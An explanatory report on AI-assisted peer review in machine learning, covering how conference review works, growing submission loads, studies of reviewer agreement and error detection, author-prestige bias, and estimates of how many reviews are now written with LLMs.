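# AI-assisted peer review: reliability, manipulation and the risks for AI safety research

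## What is peer review, and where does AI enter it?

In peer review, researchers check other researchers' work before a venue (a conference, workshop or journal) publishes it. Reviewers describe the paper's strengths and faults and score it. A more senior researcher then weighs their reviews and recommends whether to publish. In most sciences, journals are the most important venues. In computer science, which includes most research on artificial intelligence, conferences review full papers and often carry at least as much prestige as journals (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026).

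ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, gives several reasons for reviewing papers. Nobody can read everything, so review picks out the findings that deserve wide attention. It pushes authors to make their work more robust. It helps institutions decide who gets jobs and grants, and it gives policymakers and others who cannot judge the research themselves some sign of whether to believe it. The organisers also distinguish two things that reviewers judge: correctness (whether convincing evidence backs the main claims) and significance (whether the finding is new and important). They call correctness mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, and significance entirely subjective.

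### One paper's path through a conference

Suppose a doctoral student and her supervisor submit a paper to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They upload it without their names by 28 January. They may post a version with their names on it to a public preprint server at any time. They also nominate a qualified author as a reciprocal reviewer, who must review other papers as a condition of submitting. An author with four or more submissions has to serve in some role even if not nominated, with a few exemptions, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*.

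Meanwhile, reviewers "bid" on the submissions they would like to review. Software then matches papers to reviewers, partly by comparing each submission with the reviewer's own publications. The student's paper gets four reviewers and an area chair, the senior researcher who oversees its reviews. Reviewers need the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a main author, while area chairs need at least the standing of a junior professor. The process is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. ICML tells reviewers not to search the web for the papers they review, but admits that it cannot enforce this.

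Each reviewer has four weeks to review five or six papers. On ICML's form, the reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and rates its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer also gives an overall recommendation, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and a confidence score, from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain). A confidence score of 3 means that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. Average confidence in the papers that Kim and colleagues compared was about 3.6, so a fair share of the reviews came from people who said they had not carefully checked the details.

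If reviews are late or poor, the area chair recruits emergency reviewers, because ICML wants at least three good reviews for every paper. From 24 March the authors can write a rebuttal, the reviewer can respond, and the authors can answer once more, with up to 5,000 characters for each turn. Every reviewer then writes a final justification, saying whether the reply changed anything. The reviewers and the area chair discuss the paper among themselves until 12 April, and the area chair writes a meta-review that summarizes the case and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. Senior area chairs go over the borderline papers, the program chairs make the final decisions, and the student hears on 30 April. In 2026, ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%.

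The area chair has considerable discretion. ICML asks area chairs to go by the content of the reviews and not just the average score. The average alone would often be inconclusive, since the mean score in Kim and colleagues' comparison was about 3.3, between "weak reject" (3) and "weak accept" (4). Some papers are desk-rejected before this stage. In a desk rejection, the organisers or editors reject a paper without relying on reviews, for example because it breaks the formatting rules or cites papers that do not exist.

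At a journal, an editor does the area chair's job and there is no common deadline. The editor first decides whether the paper is worth reviewing, then invites reviewers one at a time. The editor may also ask for revisions and send the new version back to the same reviewers, sometimes more than once. The Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, cites a survey in which 75% of editors chose finding reviewers as the hardest part of their job.

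### Why reviewing is under strain

Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Over the same period, submissions to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, a little more than doubled. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went from about 15,000 submissions to more than 30,000 in a single year, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 edition. A table that the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) shared in October lists 55,972 for the 2027 edition, which would be nearly three times as many and more than in all earlier years combined.

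These papers need about four reviews each. ICML's main track alone took 90,822 reviews from some 17,300 people, roughly five per reviewer, and each area chair looked after about 14 papers. Most of this work is unpaid, and early-career researchers do much of it, as Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

The number of reviewers has not clearly fallen behind the number of submissions, but experienced reviewers are scarcer. AAAI nearly tripled its committee, to more than 28,000 people, while submissions doubled. Su and Su, who oversee research integrity at ICML, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. ICLR's explanation is that a field of stable size should eventually have enough qualified reviewers, but a field with many more newcomers than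 experts may not have enough people able to spot a common mistake in experimental design. About 20% of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the list of reviewers and chairs, so those papers added to the reviewing work but supplied no one to help with it.

ICLR's organisers think that much of the growth in submissions came before AI tools were good enough to matter, but that these tools now let people produce "paper-shaped objects" whose claims they cannot verify. The papers without a reviewer among their authors partly fit that worry. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee, though the organisers add that many were excellent. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* emphasises a different problem. It concludes that in some cycles this shared reviewing system for language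 research receives more good-faith, properly formatted papers than it can handle, which a better filter for junk would not solve.

Journals face the same pressure. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter in which a journal declined to consider a manuscript because its reviewing capacity had not kept pace with submissions. When reviewers are this scarce, a tool that can read a paper in minutes appeals to organisers and tired reviewers.

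### From polishing a review to writing one

A large language model (LLM), such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI system that reads and writes text. A reviewer can use one for a small part of a review or for all of it.

In light use, the reviewer writes the review and the LLM polishes the wording, so the opinions remain the reviewer's own. This was the most common use in Kim and colleagues' survey after ICML 2026, at 73.8%.

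A reviewer may also ask the LLM to explain a step in a proof, an unfamiliar method, or how the paper relates to earlier work. In the same survey, 66.5% reported using an LLM to understand the paper and 37.5% to review related work. The reviewer still forms the judgement but relies partly on the LLM's explanation, so a wrong explanation can lead to a wrong criticism. This use also creates a privacy risk, because the reviewer usually has to give the LLM a confidential manuscript.

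The next step is to ask the LLM for criticisms. It lists strengths and weaknesses, proposes questions for the authors or drafts an outline, and the reviewer chooses what to use. In 2026, ICML let some reviewers use LLMs up to this point, but prohibited all of these requests because it counted them as delegating judgement. This rule is harder to apply in a conversation than to state, because a request for an explanation can produce a criticism. A reviewer who asks why an experiment supports the paper's main claim may well be told that it doesn't.

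In the most extreme case, the LLM writes the whole review and the reviewer submits it. The reviewer may edit the review first, and may not have read the paper. Below, an *AI-assisted review* means a review by a human who used an LLM for some of the work, and an *AI review* means one whose judgments and text come from an LLM.

Conferences can also provide AI reviews openly. For its 2026 conference, AAAI supplied one official AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues built the system to work in stages. Separate passes examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, with a code interpreter for checking mathematics and a web search tool for finding earlier work. The system then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. All the reviews were produced in less than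 a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper. They were clearly labelled as AI reviews, gave no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. The label matters because it lets an area chair discount the review, which isn't possible when a reviewer passes off AI output as human work. AAAI is continuing the pilot for 2027, and now shows reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own. The Alignment journal plans the same order, so that reviewers do not anchor on the AI review.

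An LLM can also comment on a human's review instead of the paper. At ICLR in 2025, an AI system scanned more than 20,000 reviews for vague comments, criticisms that the paper had already answered, and unprofessional language. It privately sent reviewers optional suggestions, and 27% of those who received them revised their reviews. Authors can get similar help before they submit. ICLR now offers them Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which other conferences had already used.

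### How to tell a good reviewer from a bad one

To ask whether AI makes reviewing better or worse, one has to say what "better" means, and several meanings are in play.

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent reviews of the same paper agree. *Validity* is how well reviews measure what they should, such as correctness or importance. Reviews can be reliable without being valid. If four reviewers all give a 5 to a paper with a broken proof, their scores are perfectly reliable but are not a valid measure of its correctness. Similarly, an LLM that gives a paper the same verdict every time is consistent, but the verdict may still be wrong.

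*Calibration* is how well a reviewer's scores or stated confidence match the outcomes they are meant to predict. A reviewer who claims to be 90% sure of each of 20 verdicts is well calibrated if about 18 turn out right, and overconfident if only 12 do. An area chair choosing between two conflicting reviews will often rely on the more confident one, which helps only if more confident reviews are more likely to be right.

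We can be more exact about correctness, because a paper either has a serious flaw or does not. In a made-up example, a reviewer reads 100 papers, 20 of them flawed, and must flag the flawed ones and pass the rest.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed papers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound papers | 16 | 64 | 80 |

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 papers, 20 of which are flawed, and catches 15 of the flawed papers and passes 64 of the 80 sound ones. The reviewer's *sensitivity*, the share of flawed papers caught, is 75%, and the *specificity*, the share of sound papers passed, is 80%. Both numbers are needed, because a reviewer who flags every paper has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A report that an AI system "finds more errors" than humans is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the system also flags errors that are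 not there.

A reviewer with respectable sensitivity and specificity can still raise many false alarms. In the table, the reviewer flags 31 papers, of which 15, just under half, are flawed. If only 4 papers in 100 were flawed, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 3 correct flags and about 19 false ones, so roughly one flag in seven would be right. The value of a reviewer's warnings therefore depends on how common flaws are as well as on the reviewer's accuracy.

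To fill in such a table, researchers need to know which papers are flawed, and usually nobody does. Experimenters can get around this with planted flaws, which are errors they insert into a paper to see whether reviewers find them. They can't test judgments of significance in the same way, because there is no agreed list of important papers to check against. Researchers mostly compare reviewers' judgments with each other, with the venue's decision or with later citations, all of which are rather poor measures of importance.

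In AI safety research, a flawed test that passes review can reassure people about a dangerous system, and a sound warning that reviewers reject may not reach those who could act on it. Governments and companies use this research to decide how to build, release and regulate AI systems, often without the expertise to check it themselves, so they need reviews they can trust.

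## How reliable is human peer review?

The most direct way to measure the reliability of peer review is to send the same paper through it twice. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, has run this test twice, each time with about a tenth of its submissions.

### The same paper, two committees

In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of 1,678 submissions and split the reviewers at random into two committees. Each committee independently reviewed all of the chosen papers, and 166 papers completed the process. In 2021, when the conference was more than five times larger, its program chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. This time the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Has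 the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* Cortes and Lawrence give the 2014 counts below in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (or authors withdrew) | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
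| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The 23% disagreement rate in 2021 means that a second committee would replace about half of the accepted papers. Call the acceptance rate *a* and the disagreement rate *d*. If both committees accept equally many papers, half of the disagreements are papers that the first accepted and the second rejected, which is *d*/2 of all papers. The first committee accepted *a* of all papers, so the second rejected (*d*/2)/*a*, or *d*/(2*a*), of the papers that the first accepted. For 2021 that is 0.230/(2 × 0.227), or about 51%.

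Two committees that each accepted a fraction *a* of papers at random would disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of all submissions, or 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate. Each would reject 1 − *a*, or 77%, of the papers the other accepted, compared with 51% for the real committees. The real committees' disagreement was therefore about 35% lower than chance would produce, which is much better than random but still closer to random than to full agreement.

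Some of the disagreement was mild. Area chairs could mark an acceptance as one that might be bumped down, or a rejection as one that might be bumped up. If we count two decisions as agreeing whenever such a bump would have made them match, the disagreement rate falls to 16%. The program chairs also showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. Of those who answered, 48% said that the paper was borderline, 45% stood by their own decision, and 7% thought that the other committee had been right.

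Other disagreements were harder to dismiss. The two committees reached unanimous but opposite verdicts on 24 papers. In some cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they judged each to have a fatal flaw. In a normal year, only one committee would have reviewed each paper, and some of those four would presumably have appeared at the conference.

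Authors in the experiment had two chances at acceptance, and some put their effort into the copy with the better scores, which probably affected the results somewhat. For 50 papers, they commented only on that copy. This may be why the committees accepted a smaller share of the duplicated papers than of the others (22.7% against 25.8%).

### Why a stricter conference is more arbitrary

Beygelzimer and colleagues could test whether a more selective conference would make more reliable choices by accepting only papers that clearly stand out. Their committees also recommended the best papers for talks (orals and spotlights) and marked which decisions were marginal, so the researchers could work out what would have happened with a higher or lower bar.

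| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected by the other committee | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| Actual list without the weaker posters | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| Actual list | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| Actual list plus the near-misses | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

The pattern is partly arithmetic, because the chance figure is 1 − *a*, which rises as the conference accepts fewer papers. But the committees' advantage over chance also shrinks, from 35% at the actual acceptance threshold to 25% without the weaker posters and 8% for orals and spotlights. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and agreed on three.

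A paper's score can be thought of as merit plus luck, including the luck of which reviewers it gets. If the bar is fairly low, many papers clear it easily and would do so again with other reviewers. If the bar is very high, few papers have enough merit to clear it without luck. Most of those that succeed were also lucky, so they are less likely to succeed again with a second committee. Results for the top tier may exaggerate this effect, because the chairs also choose talks for their broad interest, which is a matter of taste.

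The committees disagreed about talks for only 48 of the 882 papers (5.4%) because both turned down nearly all of them, so the low rate doesn't show that they agreed on which papers deserved talks. Accepting the near-misses as well has no clear benefit. It reduces the share of accepted papers that would change with a different committee, but the advantage over chance stays at 35%.

### Has growth made reviewing noisier?

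Many researchers believe that peer review has become less reliable. The NeurIPS experiments showed no sign of a decline between 2014 and 2021, though the 2014 sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of the papers accepted in 2014 would be accepted again if the review were rerun, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

More recent evidence from ICLR is less reassuring. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a statistical model to the public first-round ratings from 2023 to 2027. The estimated correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell every year, from 0.27 to 0.19. They then simulated conferences that accept the top 32% of papers. When they reran the simulated selection, 56% of the accepted papers were accepted again with the 2023 ratings, and 47% with the 2027 ratings.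 Random selection would accept 32% of them again. The risk of rejection for a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%. The model defines a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers have in common, so these figures measure how well reviews predict other reviews, not whether the papers are right.

The drop through 2025 seems to have come from papers' scores moving closer together, not from careless reviewers. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but as clear accepts fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of all ratings, the gaps between papers narrowed, and an ordinary difference of opinion now decides more cases. The sharper drop in 2027 came mostly from ICLR's new set-up, which had four rating levels instead of six and about three reviews per paper instead of four. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that restoring the fourth review would take some 33,000 more reviews and raise the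 share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to only 60.8%.

Discussion among reviewers increases their agreement, but it may improve their judgments less than that increase suggests. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before the rebuttal and discussion to 0.33 afterwards. If reviewers were converging on the truth, two separate committees should converge as well. But at NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. Much of the added agreement may therefore come from reviewers adjusting to each other, which gives area chairs reason to be cautious about treating consensus after a discussion as independent confirmation.

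### Opinion, error and citations

Cortes and Lawrence also tried to find out where the disagreement comes from. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share, *b*ⱼ is the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's individual opinion of this paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 for the three parts. A conference can correct for leniency, because a harsh reviewer is harsh on every paper. The remaining variance is split almost evenly between shared judgement and individual opinion, which is the basis for the claim that half of the variation in scores is subjective.

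The "subjective" half can include mistakes as well as differences in taste, because the model treats a reviewer who misread the main theorem the same way as one who values novelty over rigour. An error that all the reviewers share counts towards "objective" quality. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper, this amount of subjectivity would lead a second committee to reject about 37% of the papers the first had accepted. The observed figure was about half, which is higher but within the margin of error.

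Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the papers' review scores with the logarithm of their citation counts, so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, 427 at other venues and the rest only as preprints or files online. For these the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper has since received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

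I would not take the near-zero correlation to mean that the scores of good papers are worthless.

Accepted papers nearly all had high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. For the same reason, entrance marks can barely predict grades among the students a university admitted. Area chairs also accept some low-scoring papers because they see strengths that the scores didn't reflect, which weakens the correlation further.

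Citations are also a poor measure of quality. Popular topics, useful datasets and well-known authors all attract them, and a paper can be cited often because others are refuting it. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations miss a paper's influence on industry and public policy. Most importantly, they are a poor guide to correctness. A reviewer who finds a broken proof has done the job well, even if the paper would have become famous. Citations are a rough test of whether reviewers can foresee influence. In the 2014 data, the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted influence better than the quality score did, and was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. This may be because clearly written papers both make reviewers confident and attract readers.

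### Journals and grants

Agreement between reviewers is also low outside computer science. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.17. For two reviewers who each recommend half of the papers they see, this means agreeing about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, so the average may overstate how much reviewers agree.

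The 35% improvement over chance at NeurIPS amounts to a kappa of roughly 0.35, twice the journal average. But the journal figure measures agreement between individual reviewers, while the NeurIPS figure measures agreement between whole committees, whose decisions partly average out differences between reviewers. The higher kappa therefore does not mean that conference reviewers are better.

Averaging many more reviews helps, but less than one might hope. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a 1981 study in which Cole, Cole and Simon obtained about a dozen new reviews for each of 150 grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation. The correlation between the old and new average ratings was 0.60 to 0.66, and 25–30% of the proposals would have crossed the funding line under the new ratings. This was a hard test, because the unfunded proposals in the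 sample had originally been close to the line.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Experiments with planted flaws test the validity of peer review better than measures of reviewer agreement do, because reviewers can legitimately disagree about a paper's importance but have less excuse for missing a serious error.

Medical journals ran the best-known experiments on whether reviewers notice flaws deliberately added to a paper. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, who mentioned an average of two of the weaknesses. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers with nine major errors in each. Reviewers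 caught an average of 2.6 errors (29%) on the first paper, and training made little difference.

A reviewer who took part in a *BMJ* study objects in Times Higher Education that such counts are misleading. The reviewer had named three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. Reviewers who have already found grounds to reject a paper have little reason to keep listing its faults. This is a fair criticism of the averages, but it can't explain most of the missed errors. If it did, reviewers who recommended rejection should have listed fewer errors than the rest, whereas Schroter and colleagues found that they listed more.

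Several reviewers will catch more errors than one reviewer would. If each had an independent 29% chance of noticing a given error, at least one of three would notice it 64% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones.

Reviewers did much worse in a more recent experiment at a leading AI conference. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, worked on it with the conference's program chairs between 2022 and 2024. His slides, in Khuong, Guyon and colleagues' *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), describe three variants of one paper, each with a major error in the main text, in something the paper claimed as a key contribution. The variants went through the conference's real review process and received 79 reviews. According to Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar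 Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, 54 reviews did not comment on the flawed part, 19 called it sound, and one questioned it.

Those numbers add up to 74, and it is unclear what the other five reviews said, but this hardly affects the conclusion. Even if all five had spotted the error, the detection rate would be under 8%, and a paper with four independent reviewers would have about a 27% chance that any of them noticed. With one detection in 79, the chance would be 5%. The larger problem is that all the reviews concerned variants of a single paper, and its errors may have been unusually hard to see. Shah himself lists generalizability as an important limitation. I'd trust the medical figures more as an estimate of a typical detection rate. The conference experiment is evidence that reviewers can almost unanimously miss an error in a paper's central claim. AI systems may do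 better at this task, since the best one in Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, though Litvak did not measure false alarms.

The medical experiments and Shah's have the same gap, since they measure reviewers' sensitivity but not their specificity.

### Do famous authors get better reviews?

The classic study of this question is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1982 the psychologists Peters and Ceci took 12 published papers by authors at prestigious departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them. Three journals noticed the resubmission, and the others rejected eight of the remaining nine papers.

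Boudreau points out several problems with the study. The papers were a few years old by then and may have looked dated. One of the invented institutions was the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", which would put off many reviewers more than an ordinary little-known university. The study also had no comparison group with the original names. Finally, the journals rejected about 80% of all submissions. At that rate, at least eight of nine randomly chosen papers would be rejected about 44% of the time, so the result is little help in telling prejudice from chance.

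*Nobel and Novice* (Huber et al., 2022) tested whether an author's prominence affects peer review. The researchers invited more than 3,300 people in the field to review a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher. Because both were real authors, reviewers could be shown either name, or neither, without inventing anything. Among reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name. Everyone read the same paper, so the names must have caused the difference.

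The study used only one paper in one field, and few authors are as famous as a Nobel laureate, so the usual effect is probably smaller. Some would also defend the reviewers because, as Boudreau notes, they cannot observe a paper's true quality, and an author's record is some evidence of it. But readers can already see the author's name, and they need reviewers to tell them something they can't learn from it. When reviewers rely on reputation, the paper seems more thoroughly checked than it is.

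Double-blind review should remove much of this bias, since the anonymous version fell between the other two. It works less well when reviewers can guess who wrote the paper or find a preprint that lists the authors.

### Longer reviews look better

If reviews vary so much in quality, a conference might want to reward good reviewers, which requires people who can tell a good review from a bad one. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested at NeurIPS 2022 whether people can do this.

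In one experiment, researchers took ten real reviews and padded them without adding information. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions in full sentences. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words. They then randomly assigned each of 458 reviewers and area chairs to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. On a seven-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. If one person rated an original and another rated its padded version, the padded version had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, counting ties as half.

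The bias was largest when people judged whether a review covered everything it should, which suggests that they took length as a sign of thoroughness. These evaluators had access to the paper but had not reviewed it themselves, and length might have less influence on people who knew the paper better.

Authors know their own papers well, but they have a different bias. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper, and the two reviews were similar in length and had received similar ratings from non-authors. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average. Evaluators also disagreed roughly 30% of the time about which of two reviews was better, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers.

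Research on peer review often evaluates a new policy or tool by asking people to rate the resulting reviews. A tool that only makes reviews longer or kinder could pass such a test. When correctness matters, it is safer to plant errors in papers and check whether reviewers find them, because padding a review does not help a reviewer find errors.

### What peer review does well

Boudreau examined 52 published experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies, and argues that peer review is fairly reliable at filtering out unacceptable work but much less reliable at ranking the good work that remains. He rejects the view that it is highly ineffective.

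The 2021 NeurIPS results, often cited to show that peer review is more reliable at rejecting papers than at accepting them, are weaker evidence for this than they look. A paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, so 85% of rejections would stand, compared with about half of acceptances. But the second committee rejected most papers, so 77% of rejections would have stood even if it had chosen at random. Relative to chance, the committees were no better at rejecting than at accepting.

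Reviewers' scores were somewhat related to later citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones, though the narrow range of accepted papers' scores may explain part of that difference. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, the year with the noisiest reviews of the five they studied, the typical accepted paper still ranked above 75% of all papers in quality, and the typical rejected paper ranked above only 38%. Authors also seem to take low scores seriously. In 2025 they withdrew 56% of the papers in the lowest-scoring tenth and almost none of those in the highest-scoring tenth.

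Editors and area chairs can improve on the raw scores. Simulations in *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?* show that chance plays a large part under every system of review, but a smaller one when an active editor rejects some papers before review and does more than count the reviewers' votes.

Review can also improve papers. In *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine*, Goodman and colleagues (1994) had assessors compare manuscripts from before and after review and editing, and found that the later versions reported the research better. The biggest gains were in how authors discussed their studies' limitations and how strongly they worded their conclusions. Reviewers can ask for such changes after reading the paper carefully, whereas finding a hidden error may require redoing the analysis.

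## How much peer review is already written with AI?

Reviewers rarely disclose that they used an LLM, so researchers have to estimate how many did. They can count how often words that LLMs overuse appear across thousands of reviews, which gives an overall share but doesn't show which reviews involved an LLM. They can also run each review through an AI-text detector, which estimates from the style whether an LLM wrote it. Detectors miss some AI reviews and wrongly flag some human ones. Researchers can also ask reviewers directly, but reviewers may not admit to using an LLM if the rules forbid it.

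The evidence suggests that AI now plays some part in about half or more of the reviews at big machine learning conferences. It is much less clear how many of them an LLM wrote outright. Two detectors give figures of 17% and 63% for the newest ICLR reviews.

### Counting telltale words

Some adjectives became much more common in ICLR reviews after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) found in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that a sentence in a review became almost 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous" and almost ten times as likely to contain "commendable".

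To turn this shift into an estimate, they used older reviews to measure how often human reviewers use each adjective. For comparison, they had an LLM review the papers using the conference's instructions. They then looked for the mixture of human and LLM sentences that best matched the new reviews.

A made-up example with one word shows the idea. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 31 of every 1,000 LLM sentences. If it turns up in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in the new reviews, and α is the LLM share, then 1 + 30α = 4, so α is 10%. The real method uses all non-technical adjectives at once. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of sentence *x* in human writing and *Q*(*x*) its probability in LLM writing, the estimate is the α that maximises

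Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*xᵢ*) + α*Q*(*xᵢ*)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences. On test mixtures with a known LLM share, the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs had written or substantially changed 6.5% of the review text at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. Their method also gave 1.6% to 2.4% for reviews that predate ChatGPT, so some of this is noise. They found no clear rise in LLM use in reviews at 15 Nature journals.

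These estimates measure the share of text, not the share of reviews, so 10% could mean that an LLM wrote a tenth of the reviews or a few sentences in most of them. The estimate barely changes when an LLM only corrects typos and grammar, but it rises when an LLM expands a reviewer's bullet points into paragraphs. Some of the text the method counts as AI-written therefore expresses the reviewer's own opinions.

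The estimated AI share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and among reviewers who reported low confidence or replied less to authors. This fits the idea that reviewers use LLMs when they are short of time or unsure of the subject, but doesn't prove it. The method also becomes less reliable over time. Newer LLMs may favour different words, and people who read a lot of LLM text may start to write like it.

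### Classifying reviews one at a time

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and imitations written by one LLM, then ran it on samples of later reviews. For 2025, it flagged 392 of 1,961 ICLR reviews (20.0%) and 50 of 406 reviews from the journal *Nature Communications* (12.3%). For 2022, it flagged 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews and none of 348 from the journal, so it rarely flags older human reviews. The 2025 journal sample is small, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 16%. It is also unclear how many reviews by other LLMs the detector missed.

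In November 2025, the detector company Pangram analysed all the reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that the company's software classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews. As a check, the company ran the same software on reviews from 2022. It classed none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. Pangram sells the detector and recommends in the same article that conferences use such tools, so independent tests matter.

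The 21% figure does not measure how many reviewers broke the rules, because ICLR (2025) allowed them to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. However, having an LLM write the entire review could break the conference's code of ethics.

In the newest and largest analysis, *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on several hundred thousand reviews. He set each detector's threshold so that it would flag only 1 in 1,000 reviews from before 2023. The table shows the share of ICLR reviews that each detector flagged as AI.

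| ICLR edition | Shen and Wang's detector | Pangram ("fully AI-generated") | MELD | GigaCheck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.0% | – | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | – | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | – | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | – | 21% | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | – | – | 62.7% | 16.8% |

Up to the 2025 edition, the detectors give fairly similar figures. After that, MELD's figure more than triples while GigaCheck's hardly changes, partly because MELD flags more human reviews that an LLM has polished. When Gusev had an LLM polish human reviews without changing their points, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck 7.7%. GigaCheck also misses more AI reviews. It caught 66% of a set that five LLMs wrote from the papers alone, while MELD caught all of them.

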